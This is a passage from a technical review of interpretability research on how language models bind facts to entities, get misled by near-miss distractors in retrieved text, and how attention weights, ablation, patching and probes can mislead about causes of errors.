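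The positional mechanism decided the answer almost alone for the first and last clauses, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list in Gemma-2-2B. The other models showed the same pattern. For these middle clauses, the models relied instead on the lexical mechanism if the answer was the last item in its clause, and on the reflexive mechanism if it was the first. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions. These became rarer with distance from the clause that the positional mechanism indicated, so a signal for clause 10 also favoured clauses 9 and 11.

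This blurring depends mainly on the number of items. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list with sentences that contained nothing to bind, the results changed little. With only a few clauses, the positional mechanism works well at every position in the list, which explains why earlier experiments showed no need for another mechanism.

The 20% figure describes runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms point to different answers, and is not an error rate. When they made the positional signal agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated.

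### Combining the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of the answer in each clause i. In simplified notation, it is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

P, L and R are the clauses indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on P's position in the list. The brackets equal 1 for the indicated clause and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single answer. The weights of these two terms also vary with position in the list.

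The researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R in 20-clause lists, and fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations. The table shows how closely the full formula and several reduced versions matched Gemma-2-2B's output on a task about musicians. A score of 1 means the probability distributions are identical.

| Version | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
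|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All clauses equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's "95% agreement" is the full formula's average score of 0.95, where the score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts, and treating all clauses as equally likely already scores about 0.5. The comparison uses averages over many runs and considers only the 20 candidate answers. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.92 to 0.95, but the researchers did not fit the formula to the other seven models.

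### Order of mention across different prompts

If a model represents "the second fact" in the same way in every prompt, researchers should be able to transfer that representation to a new list. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the state at the last token changes when a question switches from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to the state in a list with new names and foods. With four facts to choose from, Qwen2.5-7B then gave the intended fact's answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Adding random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

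The representation encodes the position of the fact rather than the position of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's state was closer to its usual state for the fact's position than to its usual state for the name's position. In lists of up to eight facts, the representations of later facts lay closer together, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. This fits the blurring in the middle of longer lists.

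Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. The transfer experiments can't show that models don't use the name, because they insert information from lists with different names, leaving a lexical or reflexive signal nothing to match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the matching words from their prompts, the model likewise relied on position instead. Zhou also has some evidence from lists that keep the same names, where the name explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the model's state than order alone, though a small part of the state can still decide an answer.

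### Newer architectures rely less on position

Many recent models are hybrids that encode position differently in different layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models and divided the share of positional answers by the combined share of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with standard rotary encoding and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrids, including Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The positional mechanism was therefore the most common of the three in every standard model and in none of the hybrids.

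The type of training data can also affect how a model finds the entity. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that a model trained only on text relied on position, while versions also trained on images matched by content.

To isolate the effect of architecture, Enouen and Galhotra compared three networks with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first used standard rotary encoding. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and no position encoding in its remaining layers. Restricting the layers' reach alone raised the ratio from 0.30 to 0.40, but also removing position encoding from the other layers lowered it to 0.14.

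They then hid four numbers in long essays, labelled each number with a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for one of the numbers. The table shows accuracy at 16,000 tokens.

| Words shared by all four keys | Standard | Short-range layers | Short-range layers, no position encoding elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| 1 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

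The network that relied least on position confused similar keys most often, but did better than the others at returning several values at once. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to its greater reliance on matching words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network with short-range layers and full position encoding relied on position more than the standard network did and still scored lower than it at every level of key similarity.

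### Which wrong entity, and when

In an ordinary prompt, all three terms of the formula favour the right clause. To take invented numbers, suppose the question is about clause 10 of 20, and the positional term adds 2.0 to its score and 1.8 to those of clauses 9 and 11. If the other two terms together add 4 to clause 10, its answer is about 67 times as likely as either neighbour's. If they add only 0.5, it is about twice as likely, so the two neighbours together are about as likely as the right answer. The formula implies that a blurred positional signal causes errors mainly when the other signals are weak.

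This suggests that a wrong answer will usually be a real item of the right kind. Experiments without swapped states support that. In the four-key test at 32,000 tokens, 76% to 94% of the standard network's errors were numbers that belonged to another key. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) classified 9,753 errors in a test where earlier values of a category compete with later ones. In 56%, the model gave another value from the right category, and in only 0.7% it gave a value from a different category. Most of the remaining errors contained no value at all.

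The wrong item should also tend to come from a neighbouring clause. The evidence comes from swapped states in artificial lists, and the error counts from the four-key test don't separate neighbouring keys from distant ones. A near-miss passage may do more harm right next to the gold passage than several passages away, but this is only an inference.

Errors should be most common in the middle of a long series of similar items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closer to real documents by adding up to 500 tokens of filler between clauses. As the total filler grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism in Gemma-2-2B weakened and the positional signal became blurrier, almost disappearing for the first half of the list apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long contexts. But the filler contained no competing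 facts, so the test doesn't show what happens when the filler includes near misses.

Similar names should increase errors by making the lexical signal less selective, as in the four-key test. The formula has no term for a partial match, so applying it to "Harwick Bridge" and "Harwick Tunnel" goes beyond what the researchers tested. A shared name can also lead to the wrong fact about the right entity. In one of Zhou's tests, each person ate one thing and carried another. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes named what a person carried when asked what that person ate. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that models index facts by both entity and relation, like cells in a table, so a model could select the right entity but the wrong relation.

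Outdated facts may also remain available as wrong answers. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told models that Box R contained a rabbit and Box S a sock, then that the two items had been swapped. The models kept the original bindings and applied the swap only when asked about a box. In Gemma-2-9B, giving one group of attention heads the attention pattern from a prompt that required the other location raised the logit of "rabbit", the box's old content, by 6.8 points. If the same holds for retrieved documents, a passage announcing a change would not erase the earlier fact, and the model would have to apply the change correctly each time it answered.

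There is little evidence from natural documents on any of these mechanisms. The nearest test is Zhou's, which used short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences. Adding the averaged change still selected the intended fact in 45% of cases in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) uses two sets of questions about Wikipedia text and counts errors in which the model's wrong answer appears in the passage, but it doesn't record where that answer appears relative to the right one or which mechanism selected it.

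*Legible Failures* (2026) reports that a model's states often still contain the right binding after a mistake, and that probes can recover it. Restating the binding can be enough to correct the answer. In the competing-variables task, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly when 1,024 tokens separated the fact from the question. It answered 399 correctly when *Attention Deficits in Language Models* repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. This works only if someone already knows which pairing the question needs.

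## Where attention weights and causal tests disagree

The binding experiments changed internal states and checked whether the answer changed. Other studies of distraction show a heatmap, where darker shading marks tokens that received more attention. If a model answers wrongly and the heatmap is dark over a near-miss passage, the passage seems to have caused the error. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat heavy attention to distractors when a model answers wrongly as a sign that it relied on them.

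The passage that gets the most attention can contribute less to an error than a passage that gets less. In a hypothetical example, a head at the final position puts 0.60 of its attention weight on passage A, 0.30 on passage B and 0.10 on the attention sink. Full attention to A would raise the logit of a wrong answer by 0.1 points, and full attention to B would raise it by 2.0. The sink adds nothing. A contributes 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 points and B contributes 0.30 × 2.0 = 0.60, so B contributes ten times as much to the error as A with half the attention weight.

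Masking a passage removes its contribution, but softmax then divides its weight among the remaining tokens:

| Condition | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on sink | Push toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| B masked | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| A masked | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Masking B removes most of the push toward the wrong answer. Masking A more than doubles it, because much of A's attention weight then shifts to B. A researcher who masked only A might conclude that A had protected the model from the wrong answer, although A itself pushed slightly toward it.

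### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital notes and answering questions. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most attention should also matter most by other measures, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction.

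Neither expectation held consistently. The researchers measured each word's importance by deleting it and recording the change in output. They then compared the ranking by importance with the ranking by attention, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.3 on film reviews and 0.16 on questions about CNN news articles. They also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but it still classified the review as negative when the researchers moved the attention to other words such as "was". An exception was the detection of diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the output.

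*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts a similar 2019 result from Serrano and Smith. Removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes had a drastic effect.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly for each text, which doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

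In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some tasks barely needed attention. On one news-sorting task, a network forced to attend equally to every word scored 96.0 out of 100, compared with 96.4 for the normal network. On the other tasks, they trained networks to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave the resulting weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this simpler network scored 90.5 with the original weights, 86.3 with equal weights and 70.0 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets tested this way, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

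### Adding the value vectors

Neither of these studies tested a transformer. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. In the notation used so far, this measure is aᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼO‖.

BERT puts a large share of its attention on a marker that separates two passages and has no content of its own. The measure showed that the marker contributes little despite this attention, because its vectors are short. These vectors tended to be shorter when the marker's attention weight was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

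Length still doesn't show which answer a vector favours. Passage B could have a long vector that encodes its topic and has no effect on the year. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore included direction:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · (‖vⱼO‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(vⱼO, oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the combined output of all heads in the layer. The cosine is positive when a token's contribution points in the same direction as oᵢ and negative when it points in the opposite direction.

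One experiment compared measures of token importance on four generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each measure, the researchers set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. A better measure should pick tokens whose removal does more damage. Raw attention did worst, adding vector length helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement.

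A contribution weight measures agreement with the layer's output, which may be largely unrelated to the choice between two years. The relevant direction for studying distraction separates the wrong answer's logit from the right one's.

### What holds for generative models

Experiments on generative models suggest that attention averaged over all heads is an unreliable guide to which text influenced an answer, but that the attention of well-chosen heads can be a good one.

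In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) defined a piece of text as influencing a response if masking it, so that the model can't read it, makes the response less likely. They trained a coefficient for each attention head so that the weighted sum of attention predicted the effects of masking. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each. Attributing a new response then required no masking, yet the predictions were about as accurate as those of methods that need dozens of masked runs per response. The predictions stayed accurate even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly.

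In one example, the model correctly states that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attends to the three distances in the text, while two others attend to unrelated words. On HotpotQA, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by average attention did. Attention weights can therefore predict causal effects, but only after causal tests have identified which heads to rely on.

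Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four small models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens, but predictions did not improve consistently in any model. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without determining its behaviour. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that raising attention to words with little content in all heads alike did not reliably improve predictions. They also did not confirm that attention rose at longer distances, though many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

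A heatmap also may not show a distractor that matters. When Huynh and colleagues added five irrelevant images to a prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 13.1 points, but the share of the final position's attention that went to images rose only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The distraction was visible at the question's tokens, where most of the attention to images went to irrelevant ones. This fits the blocking experiments, which pointed to the same tokens.

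Theory has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as an explanation is mistaken and that part of the attention matrix has a causal role. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Changing the attention of chosen heads

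*Focus Directions*, by Zhu and colleagues, tests the causal role of attention by changing the attention weights directly. The researchers ranked heads by their attention to the gold document, averaged across the answer's tokens and across half of the 2,654 questions. They kept the other half for testing. They call the highest-ranked heads contextual heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 37 of 672 heads gave the gold document more than 10% of their attention on average. Only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also in the top 20 by copy score.

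The accuracy gain from shifting these heads toward the gold document grew as the researchers altered up to 20 heads, then shrank as they altered more. With the strongest shift applied to 600 heads, accuracy fell below that of the unaltered model.

Zhu and colleagues made their focus directions, the trained vectors that work without a marked gold document, as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts that contain only the gold document, and record each head's queries and keys.
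2. Give each head two trainable vectors, one to add to its queries and one to add to its keys.
3. Train the vectors to increase attention from the answer to the gold document, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
4. On a new prompt, multiply the vectors by a strength α and add them in the chosen heads. A negative α reverses the effect.

The training prompts contained no distractors, so the vectors could succeed by moving attention from the sink to any document at all. This probably explains why attention to distractors did not fall when Zhu and colleagues used the vectors on prompts with 20 documents. The table shows what happened to the top contextual head and to accuracy when they altered 20 heads:

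| Strength α | Attention on gold document | Attention on strongest distractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 59.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 65.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 45.8% |

At α = 1, the gold document received more attention than in the unaltered model, but accuracy was almost 14 points lower. Accuracy tracked the gold document's lead in attention over the strongest distractor more closely than its total share of attention. The next four heads show a similar pattern. A change this strong may also have disrupted the heads in other ways.

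The researchers then tried the vectors on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. These are the changes in score for three instruction-tuned models at 32,000 tokens, with α = 0.2 in 20 heads:

| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated item | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | −2.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Ranking passages | +3.5 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
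| Classifying with many examples | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Questions about long documents | −0.7 | +1.5 | −2.6 |

Ranking improved in all three models, but Llama got worse at answering from retrieved passages, the task closest to the training data. Some gains were much larger, such as Qwen's rise from 48 to 63 on a needle test at 64,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues count improvements in 34 of 48 cases, but chance alone would produce many such improvements because a case counts if any of four settings beats the unaltered model, including two that reverse the vectors.

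The shift toward a marked document is strong evidence that attention in these heads affects the answer. The HELMET results show that a general increase in attention to the context is a much less reliable remedy.

### How causal tests can mislead

Zeroing a component can do damage unrelated to the information it carries, because it puts the model in an abnormal state. For example, the token that marks the beginning of a text, which serves as an attention sink, can't read anything after it, so it carries no information about what follows. But when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vectors toward zero in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, predictions steadily worsened. They propose that these vectors cancel small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens. If so, zeroing them upsets a balance that later layers depend on.

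There is also evidence that other components compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of factual recall, switching off one attention layer caused another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on other text, then compared the loss of its direct contribution with the actual change in the logit. If the direct contribution falls by 2.0 points but the logit falls by only 0.5, other components must have made up the remaining 1.5. Other components compensated for many heads in later layers, but only partly. A suspected distraction head may therefore matter in the intact model even if switching it off has little effect.

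Besides redistributing attention weight, masking can cut connections that the model needs. Huynh and colleagues found that blocking attention from the text to irrelevant images made few correct answers wrong. But blocking attention from each image to everything before it made 57% of correct answers wrong and corrected only 10% of the errors. A researcher who tried only the second mask might conclude that the irrelevant images had little to do with the errors.

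Masking text also leaves a gap in the position numbers, which may lower accuracy by itself, as the dispute over masked filler showed. Deleting the text closes the gap but moves the remaining passages closer together. Replacing the text avoids both problems. When Huynh and colleagues replaced five irrelevant images with black ones of the same size, accuracy across three models fell by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the original images, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the images showed.

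Patching requires a clean run and a corrupted run, and the result depends on how they differ. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) ran factual prompts normally and then with part of the text corrupted. They copied single internal states from the normal run into the corrupted one and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. When they added a passage to the prompt, the effect of restoring the state at the last token of the question's subject shrank about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2.

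Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the passage and make little use of memory. But restoring a state may have less effect partly because corruption lowers the answer's probability less when the passage still supplies the answer. If corruption lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, restoring a state can recover up to 0.8. With the passage, the probability may fall only to 0.85, which leaves almost nothing to recover. Their conclusion is still consistent with another of their tests, in which blocking the final token from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 20% to 25% without the passage and by less than 5% with it.

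In distraction studies, the clean run usually lacks the distractor and has no states for its tokens, so researchers can patch only the text that both prompts share. Restoring a state also undoes earlier changes, as in the experiments by Kukreja and colleagues.

### Matching the method to the claim

Combining attention with patching doesn't remove the need to test each token's effect directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores tokens by multiplying the effect of patching a head by the head's value-weighted attention to each token, which gives more weight to heads that affect the answer. But patching changes the head's whole output, so the score still relies on attention and vector length to attribute the effect to particular tokens.

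Showing that a distractor caused an error is easier than showing how it did. A researcher can replace the distractor with neutral text of the same length and see whether the answer becomes correct. Tracing the error to particular heads requires changing only those heads and comparing the result with the same change in randomly chosen heads.

| Method | What it measures | Typical error | Claim about distraction it can support |
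|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Where a head reads | Ignores what the head writes | The model attends more to distractors when it errs |
| Value-weighted attention | How much a head writes from each token | Ignores which answer the vector favours | The head writes a large vector from the distractor |
| Direct logit attribution | A component's direct effect on a token's logit | Misses effects through later layers | The head directly favours the distractor's answer |
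| Probe | Information in internal states | The model may not use the information | The model's states distinguish relevant from irrelevant text |
| Setting attention weights | The effect of moving attention | Changes the shares of evidence and distractors together | Attention in these heads affects the answer |
| Ablation | The effect of losing a component | Creates abnormal states; other components compensate | The component contributes to distraction on these prompts |
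| Masking | The effect of blocking a route | Redistributes weight; may cut useful connections or leave position gaps | The distractor affects the answer through this route |
| Patching | The effect of restoring a state | Also undoes earlier changes; depends on the clean run | The state contains changes that contribute to the error |
| Replacing the distractor | The effect of the passage's content | The replacement may have its own effect | This passage caused the error |

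## Probing: relevance a model represents but does not use

When a model gives the tunnel's year for the Harwick Bridge, it may have failed to represent which year belonged to the bridge, or its internal states may contain the right year even though it outputs the wrong one. Correcting the first kind of error requires changing how the model processes the prompt, while a change late in the computation might be enough to correct the second, because the information is already there.

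A probe can help show whether a model lacked the information for a correct answer or had it and still answered wrongly. Researchers train the probe to predict the correct answer from the model's internal state at the last token, then apply it to prompts the model answered wrongly. If it predicts the right answer on these much more often than chance, the internal state contained information about the answer for at least some of them.

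A probe's accuracy can easily be misleadingly high. An internal state has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can memorize a few hundred training examples, and only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. Choosing the layer with the highest test score inflates that score. A probe may also rely on a shortcut, such as picking the last year mentioned in the prompt.

Comparing average accuracy can also mislead. *Cognitive Dissonance*, which examines why probes and outputs disagree, gives the example of a model that is right about 70% of the time while a probe on its states is right 75% of the time. If the model is nearly undecided on many questions, the probe may just break ties slightly better, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden knowledge about the other 5% of questions.

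### Locating the right document

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made an early case that models locate information they then fail to use. They gave Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma either 100 pairs of random keys and values or 30 documents, with one item containing the answer. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict that item's position in the prompt. They tested the probes on prompts whose pairs and documents did not appear in the training data.

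For the key-value pairs, the probe at the best layer located the right item almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. For the documents, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position of the right document. Models also answered less accurately when the right information was at a position that took more layers to locate.

However, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document is a different task from answering a question about it. A model could find the right document and then misread it. Matching a random key is also an easy test of relevance, because only one item in the prompt contains that key.

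### Eight pairs and one question

*Legible Failures* uses one task for both the probe and the model. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens and then names one of the nouns. The model has to give the action word paired with that noun. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training.

The researchers tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, running each three times on 600 prompts. They used a third of the prompts to train the probe, a third to choose the layer and a third for the final measurement. A random guess among the eight action words would be right 12.5% of the time.

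On prompts that the models answered wrongly, the probe found the right word about 32% of the time, which was 19.6 percentage points above this baseline of 12.5% (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6 points). Its accuracy ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B. These results cover 14 models, because the other two made too few errors to measure.

The probe therefore missed the right word in about two thirds of failures. If it decodes the right word in some failures and performs at chance among the eight words in the rest, the right pairing was decodable in only about 22% of all failures. A more powerful probe might decode it in more of them.

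To rule out shortcuts, the researchers kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that only detected which words were present, or which came last, would give the same answer every time and score 0.125. The actual probe scored 0.371 above this baseline on average, and beat it in 15 of the 16 models. In a separate implementation with four pairs and no random tokens, the probe also found the right word in 47% to 80% of failures, compared with a baseline of 25%.

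The result did not extend to pairings that changed. The probe did little better than the baseline on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers both when a later instruction replaced a pairing and when a pairing applied only within a stated part of the prompt.

### Steering toward the probe's answer

To test whether the model could use this information, the researchers changed its internal state so that it moved from the word the model had chosen toward the word the probe had read:

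h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

Here h is the state at the last token, and each μ is the average training state for one action word. The strength α was 0.5. The method does not require the prompt's correct label, and it has no effect when the probe agrees with the model.

This test used six pairs and 256 code-like tokens. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 0.168.

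| Model | Accuracy before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Repaired when steering toward the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 7% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 21% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 36% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
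| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 6% | 100% |

The repair turns correct answers into errors when the probe misclassifies them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this happened to more than a third of correct answers, and accuracy rose only because the model had twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. Steering by the same amount in a random direction repaired 2% to 18% of errors, so the choice of direction matters.

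The last column separates two causes of failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering toward the true answer almost always worked, so the main problem was the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering toward the true answer repaired only 18% of errors, so the state at that layer has little control over the output. The separate implementation, which did not tune the layer for each model, had the same problem in four models outside the Pythia family. It repaired at most 19% of their errors, and at most 38% when it steered toward the true answer.

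The researchers also tried writing the probe's reading into the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points in six models, but lowered it by 5.3 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94% accurate. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved the most, from 28% to 69%. This gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe found the right word in only 14% of the model's failures.

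It remains unclear why the models do not use the pairing. Lower sensitivity to the relevant direction does not explain it, because the output is at least as sensitive to that direction when the model fails as when it succeeds.

### Relevant, near-miss and random documents

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied whole documents in three larger models: Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They used 200 questions from each of four datasets. GPT-5 sorted the retrieved documents into those that supported the answer and near misses, which were only similar to the question. Random documents came from searches for other questions.

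When the prompt contained a single document, the state at the last token moved furthest from its value for the question alone if the document was random, and moved little if it was relevant. Much of this movement seems to reflect the model declining to answer. Given a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer 98% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer without one. The base model declined only 4%, and its states hardly moved.

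Near misses had a more mixed effect. On the same questions, the tuned model answered 8.5% correctly and 30% incorrectly, and declined to answer 62%. The base model still answered 80% correctly.

In Llama4, prompts with random documents became distinguishable from the others around layer 23. Relevant documents and near misses stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still partly overlapped at the final layer. Yeh and Li conclude that models have limited ability to tell near misses from real evidence. But they base this on plots that show only the two directions in which the states vary most. None of their five probe tests compares a relevant document with a near miss, so a probe might separate them along a direction that the plots omit.

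They also argue that one relevant document keeps the model's internal state stable when other documents are present. In most cases, a probe could barely distinguish a prompt with only a relevant document from one with three near misses added. Its accuracy was 46% to 74%, where 50% is chance, except in two cases above 90%. But adding the near misses lowered answer accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and difficulty, by 1 to 9 points on questions the model could answer unaided and 8 to 24 points on the others. Similar internal states are therefore weak evidence that a model has ignored the near misses.

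### Choosing passages with the model's own states

If a model's states distinguish relevant passages, they could be used to filter its prompt. Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, first tested this without any training, on NoLiMa questions and the model Nemotron-3-Nano:

1. They split the text into passages and averaged each head's key vectors over each passage.
2. They averaged the head's query vectors over the question.
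3. They took the dot product of the two averages and averaged the result over all heads in a layer.
4. They ranked the passages by this score.

The ranking found the evidence more often than random selection. Since few heads specialize in retrieval, averaging over all heads probably hides some of what the model represents.

The full UNREAL system reads the residual stream instead of the keys and queries. It leaves the model unchanged but adds fewer than 500,000 trained parameters, mainly 64 vectors placed after the question. It uses the states at those positions as a search query to rank passages of about 140 tokens, then gives the top-ranked passages to the same model as text. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, the system raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.8%. In a search of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the best version ranked all the needed evidence in the top ten for 73.2% of HotpotQA questions,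 compared with 49.1% for the best conventional system.

UNREAL's results are not evidence that the model had already identified the right passage when it failed on the full prompt. UNREAL processes each passage separately, so a near-miss passage can't affect how the model represents the evidence. Its parameters were trained on questions with marked evidence. Its search query also draws on five passages found by keyword matching. Without them, the HotpotQA figure falls from 72.9% to 56.7% in the one model tested this way.

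Kinderman and colleagues also kept the gold passage in the prompt and added either retrieved distractors or the same number of random ones. The retrieved distractors lowered the NoLiMa score more, and the gap grew with the number of distractors. Keeping more of UNREAL's top-ranked passages raised accuracy at first, because it included more of the evidence, but then lowered it. A selector based on the model's own states can therefore still select harmful distractors.

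### Do internal states contain more than outputs?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its outputs. They averaged the difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers over 50 example questions to get a direction, and picked the answer option whose state lay furthest along it. In five models, this method beat the models' own scores by 10 to 32 points on science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

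The models' own scores may have been too easy to beat, because they were the average log-probability of each option's text. The models might have done better if asked to choose an option by letter. The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. On TriviaQA, Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each question and used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in format between the generated answers and the examples that defined the direction.

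Other studies find that probes add little to simpler ways of detecting errors:

- Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that the model's confidence in its answer detected errors better than a probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters.
- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models.
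- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the question's category.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found gains in all four of its tests, but they were small, at 0.002 to 0.06 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

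*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides further evidence of hidden knowledge. Linear models trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately from language models' internal states than the language models did in their written answers. The advantage was largest for less common statistics.

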